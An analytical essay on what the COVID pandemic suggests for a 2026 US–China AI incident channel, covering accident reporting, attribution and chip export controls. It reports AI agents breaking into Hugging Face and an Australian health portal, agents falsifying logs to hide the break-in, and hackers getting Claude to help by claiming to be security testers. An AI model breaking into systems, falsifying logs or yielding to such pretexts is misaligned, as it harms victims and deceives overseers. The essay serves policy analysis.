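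Earlier warning from China might have saved many lives or very few. A University of Southampton model found that if China had imposed its controls three weeks earlier, it would have had 95% fewer cases by the end of February 2020. If the remaining 5% had doubled every four days, the world would have gained only about 17 days. If health workers had found and isolated all of those cases, there might have been no pandemic. Even a 5% chance of that would have saved about 750,000 lives on average, about as many as sharing vaccines would have saved by some estimates. Nobody knows the real chance, and governments that wasted most of February might also have wasted the extra 17 days.

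## What the pandemic suggests about US–China cooperation on AI risk

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents. Its main purpose is also early warning. Each government fears that an AI system from the other country could break into its computers before anyone has explained what is happening. So far the two have exchanged mostly vague promises, while Washington has tightened its limits on the chips that Chinese companies use to build AI systems. The pandemic is a fairly good guide to how governments will report AI accidents and assign blame for them, but a poorer guide to the dispute over chips.

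### Pandemics, reactors and aircraft

In May 2020 Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, published *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*. "Slow takeoff" means that AI becomes very powerful over years rather than days. Some researchers had hoped this would give people time to learn from small failures, notice warning signs and agree there was a problem. Krakovna thought the pandemic was discouraging on all three counts. A few governments had learned from SARS, but many hesitated even when they could see hospitals filling up abroad.

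Her post is more about preparation than about relations between rivals. Writers on AI have often turned to nuclear history to understand such relations. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the failed attempts in the 1940s to put atomic energy under an international authority. They found that radical plans can win broad support when a technology is dangerous enough, but that this support may be cynical and that secrecy is an obstacle.

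A later nuclear agreement is closer to what Washington and Beijing are now attempting. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government announced nothing for two days, until workers at a Swedish power plant detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted a treaty that obliges them to report nuclear accidents that could endanger other countries. The superpowers could accept this partly because wind would carry radiation from a serious accident abroad, where other countries would detect it anyway. But outsiders may never detect an accident on an AI company's own servers.

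Other researchers prefer aviation as a model. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) describes a public database of AI failures inspired by the records that airlines and regulators share. American pilots can also report their own mistakes confidentially to a system that NASA has run since 1976, and the regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation. These protections address the fear of punishment that kept officials in Wuhan quiet. But a full account of how an AI agent broke into a network could help an enemy do the same, while an airline's safety records have little military value.

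### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. Four participants quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) said the Chinese delegation dismissed American fears of runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

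That November, Biden and Xi agreed in Peru that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement would still allow AI to analyse radar data or suggest targets, as long as a person decided whether to launch. It was therefore narrower than the Los Angeles Times's description of it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control.

The Trump administration at first had little interest in continuing the talks. It changed its mind in the spring of 2026, after an AI model called Mythos alarmed both governments. Anthropic, the American company that developed Mythos, had kept it from general release because of its skill at breaking into computer systems. In September the two sides held what China's commerce ministry called their first dialogue on AI, as part of their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days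 later Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to continue the dialogue and set up the incident channel.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the two countries had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Chinese officials kept saying "artificial intelligence". In March 2020, disagreement over the name "Wuhan virus" had prevented the G7 from issuing a joint statement, but this time each government used its own term and the agreement to hold a dialogue survived.

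Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on television that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the Chinese account, published by the state news agency Xinhua and carried by Global Times (2026), Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but he did not mention armed forces.

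VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the Shenzhen meeting includes the military agreement. Centrum.cz's Czech news article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or only approve the operation as a whole. The difference is large because a single approval could cover thousands of targets that a machine had chosen. The Shenzhen promise is even looser than the G20's March 2020 promise to keep medical supplies moving, since only one side has described it.

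### Is the channel working yet?

There is no public sign that anyone has used the incident channel or that it is ready. When the White House announced the channel, Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other. On 17 November it was still unclear from public statements who would staff it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

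The next round of the dialogue should have settled some of this. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, dated the round 27 November. It is unclear whether the meeting took place, and neither government seems to have published any results by early December.

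The two armed forces are working on a separate agreement about crisis communication, and their officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. The article also reports that Beijing suspended a hotline in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and that it took more than a year to agree to restore it. China also declined a call from the American defence secretary in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Beijing has treated hotlines as something it can withdraw to show anger, so the incident channel could fail when the two governments most need it.

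Trump says Xi will attend the G20 summit at a Trump golf resort near Miami on 14 and 15 December. The official themes are deregulation, energy security and new technologies, according to Mediafax's *Putin l-a refuzat pe Trump* (2026). Washington has cut the G20's agenda and has not invited the heads of the IMF and the World Bank, as myportal.gr's *Δεν προσκαλούν τους επικεφαλής του ΔΝΤ και της Παγκόσμιας Τράπεζας στη G20* reports. Any news on AI will therefore probably come from Trump and Xi's own meeting, where they already have tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce to settle.

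### Reporting an accident

No treaty requires governments to report AI accidents the way the International Health Regulations require them to report outbreaks. An incident in 2026 shows how slowly information about an accident can emerge. In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. They tried to hide it by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July.

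In the other case, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for health data. OpenAI appears to have learned of the intrusion in August and told the Australian government in September. A rule requiring companies to report intrusions within 24 hours of discovering them would have made a large difference in Australia but none in the Hugging Face case, where the victim knew before the developer did.

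Australia is also an American ally. If the portal had belonged to a Chinese province, OpenAI would have had no obvious official to call, and it might have worried about breaking American rules or revealing how its agent had got in. The incident channel could solve that problem, but only if the developer notices the incident and tells its own government, and that government tells the other one. If each of these three steps succeeds 80% of the time, the other government hears about only about half of all incidents (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

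Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. California has required this since January 2026, but the reports go to a state office. The law also defines incidents mainly by death, injury or a risk of catastrophe, so a break-in at a data portal might not count.

Sharing warnings about AI is easier in one respect than sharing warnings about outbreaks was for WHO. An outbreak can begin in any of nearly 200 countries, while most of the companies that build the most advanced AI are in the United States or China, so a channel between those two governments could cover most of them. But an AI incident could harm people in any country. Australia, for example, would be outside the channel and would have to rely on the United States or China to pass on what they learned.

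Whether companies will want to report incidents depends partly on who else might find out. A company that admits an intrusion risks lawsuits and bans on its products, much as South Africa faced travel bans after reporting Omicron. But the victim may discover the intrusion anyway, so the company gains little from secrecy. It gains more from hiding an accident that stays inside the company, such as a model disabling its own monitoring, because the developer may hold the only evidence, as the laboratories in Wuhan may.

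### Attributing an attack

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude model to attack about 30 companies and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. The hackers had got it to cooperate by claiming that they worked for a security firm and were testing defences. Anthropic said it had high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, but China denied involvement.

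Anthropic had much better evidence about the hacking than American intelligence agencies had about the origin of the virus. It could see the hackers' accounts and every instruction they had typed, whereas the Chinese government controlled the best evidence about the virus. But Anthropic published few technical details that outsiders could check, so a neutral expert could not confirm its conclusion, and China could easily deny it. Anthropic also campaigns for limits on chip sales to China, which gives Chinese officials another reason to dismiss what it says.

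It is often harder to tell an accident from an attack than to identify where it came from. Suppose an agent from an American company shuts down the computers of a Chinese hospital, and officials in Beijing think an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely. Washington then sends a message saying that it was an accident. If it would send such a message with probability 0.8 after a real accident, and with probability 0.4 as a lie after an attack, Bayes' rule gives

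odds of an accident = 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2 to 1

so the message raises the probability of an accident from 50% to 67%. Now suppose the message comes with the agent's logs and instructions for stopping it. If an attacker would hand these over only 10% of the time, and an honest government still would 80% of the time, the odds become 8 to 1 and the probability 89%. A channel is worth far more if it carries information that an attacker would not want to give away.

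Setting up a channel also makes silence more suspicious. With the first set of numbers, an honest government stays silent 20% of the time and an attacker 60%, so hearing nothing lowers the probability of an accident to 25%. But Washington might be silent only because the company had not noticed the attack, just as OpenAI did not notice the July attack for a week. A government that joins a channel without requiring its companies to report incidents could look guiltier than if it had never joined.

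### Chips are not masks

On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rule also covers chips in other countries' data centres, where Chinese companies had been renting computing power. The best chip China can buy is still the H200, a second-tier chip made by the American company Nvidia, and its sale requires a licence.

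US restrictions on chip sales only partly resemble the mask bans of 2020. Governments held back masks because they needed them, but the United States restricts chip sales to slow a rival, so it has no reason to stop when chips become plentiful.

Chip limits are also less likely to spread from country to country as the mask bans did. If the United States refuses to sell to China, other countries can buy the chips that Chinese companies would have bought. They therefore feel no similar pressure to copy the ban, and Washington has had to persuade them. In mid-November nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and Britain, signed a declaration with the United States on protecting AI supply chains, according to etnet's *美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry objected to "small circles" in AI.

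Retaliation is the more relevant danger, as it was for 3M when the White House asked the company to stop exporting respirators. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earth metals, which American manufacturers need, then suspended its broadest controls under the trade truce. China has also proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that can be used for hacking, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*.

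Chinese companies are making their own replacements for the chips they cannot buy, as mask importers tried to do with masks in 2020. Alibaba is training its next model on its own chips. Mask factories expanded within weeks, but Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". He has an interest in saying so, though Gulf News also reports that the latest restrictions have slowed some Chinese models.

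Unlike the mask bans, chip limits have a safety argument in their favour. Bessent says the American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and a larger lead might give American companies time to be careful, though they might not use it that way. The limits also reinforce Beijing's suspicion that the United States talks about AI risk to hold China back. That suspicion did much to spoil the Geneva talks.

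They have not ended the talks, however. China's foreign and commerce ministries condemned the November rule, but Xi still met Trump three days later and spoke of working together on AI safety. The two countries also kept cooperating on poor countries' debts in 2020 despite their fight over WHO. If the round planned for 27 November did not take place, the chip rule is one possible reason, but neither government has given it as the reason.

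An American company that keeps a model like Mythos from Chinese users could still share repairs for the software flaws it finds with the model. Unlike a mask, a repair for widely used software can protect everyone at almost no extra cost. But a repair also shows attackers where the flaw was, and spies in both countries may prefer to keep a useful flaw secret.

### What the two governments could agree in advance

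The governments have yet to agree on what would trigger an alert. Triolo suggests notifying the other country whenever an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to computers there. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a hospital shutdown. An intrusion like the Australian one would require an alert under Triolo's proposal, but probably not under the narrower approach Chan expects.

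The pandemic favours the lower threshold, at least for a first notice between technical staff. The International Health Regulations let a slow assessment postpone the deadline for reporting an outbreak. A deadline that runs from when a company discovers the intrusion would leave less room for delay. But presidents can't deal with every intrusion. Gian Luca Burci's complaint about WHO's all-or-nothing alarm suggests using several levels, and Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says that leaders should hear quickly if an incident affects nuclear command systems. None of this guarantees that anyone will act on a warning, as most governments showed when they wasted February 2020 after WHO had raised its highest alarm.

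There is stronger evidence for arranging investigations before an accident happens. WHO had to negotiate access to Wuhan after the accusations had begun. In aviation, rules agreed in advance give the country where an aircraft crashes the lead in the inquiry and the country that built it a right to take part. When a China Eastern Airlines Boeing 737 crashed in March 2022, killing 132 people, American investigators travelled to China within two weeks despite bad relations between the two governments, and their laboratory in Washington helped to read the recorders. The rules secured the investigators' access, but three years later China still had not published a final report.

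If Wuhan's laboratories released their records now, they would face suspicion of having edited them. AI companies could protect themselves from the same suspicion by giving a neutral body a digital fingerprint of their logs every day. This is a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the logs later, and it reveals nothing about their contents. But it cannot show that the logs were accurate to begin with, and OpenAI's agents falsified theirs. It also does not help with models that anyone can download, including many Chinese ones, because people run them on their own computers and the developer has no logs.

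Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), wants the two governments' next talks to cover what developers must do before they release an AI system. Preventing accidents is better than reporting them, and such talks would build on the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expected in November. But governments' pre-pandemic ratings of their own readiness did not predict how well they coped, so a promise by each side to test its models means little unless someone else can check the tests. Trump has also said he opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI.

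The proposal to keep technical contacts separate from political disputes has the most mixed record. Existing working relationships helped central banks in 2020 and health experts in the Ebola response, but they were of little use in Wuhan once the Chinese government restricted information. Technical staff are most useful in the first hours of a crisis, before leaders decide what information to withhold.

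Triolo thinks dedicated technical staff could run the channel from existing AI safety institutes or new regulators. For now, the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. This has some advantages, since both men can get decisions from their presidents and both governments want the trade talks to continue. But it also means that AI accidents are discussed alongside tariffs and chips. According to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), the trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. If the truce collapses, the AI talks could easily end too.
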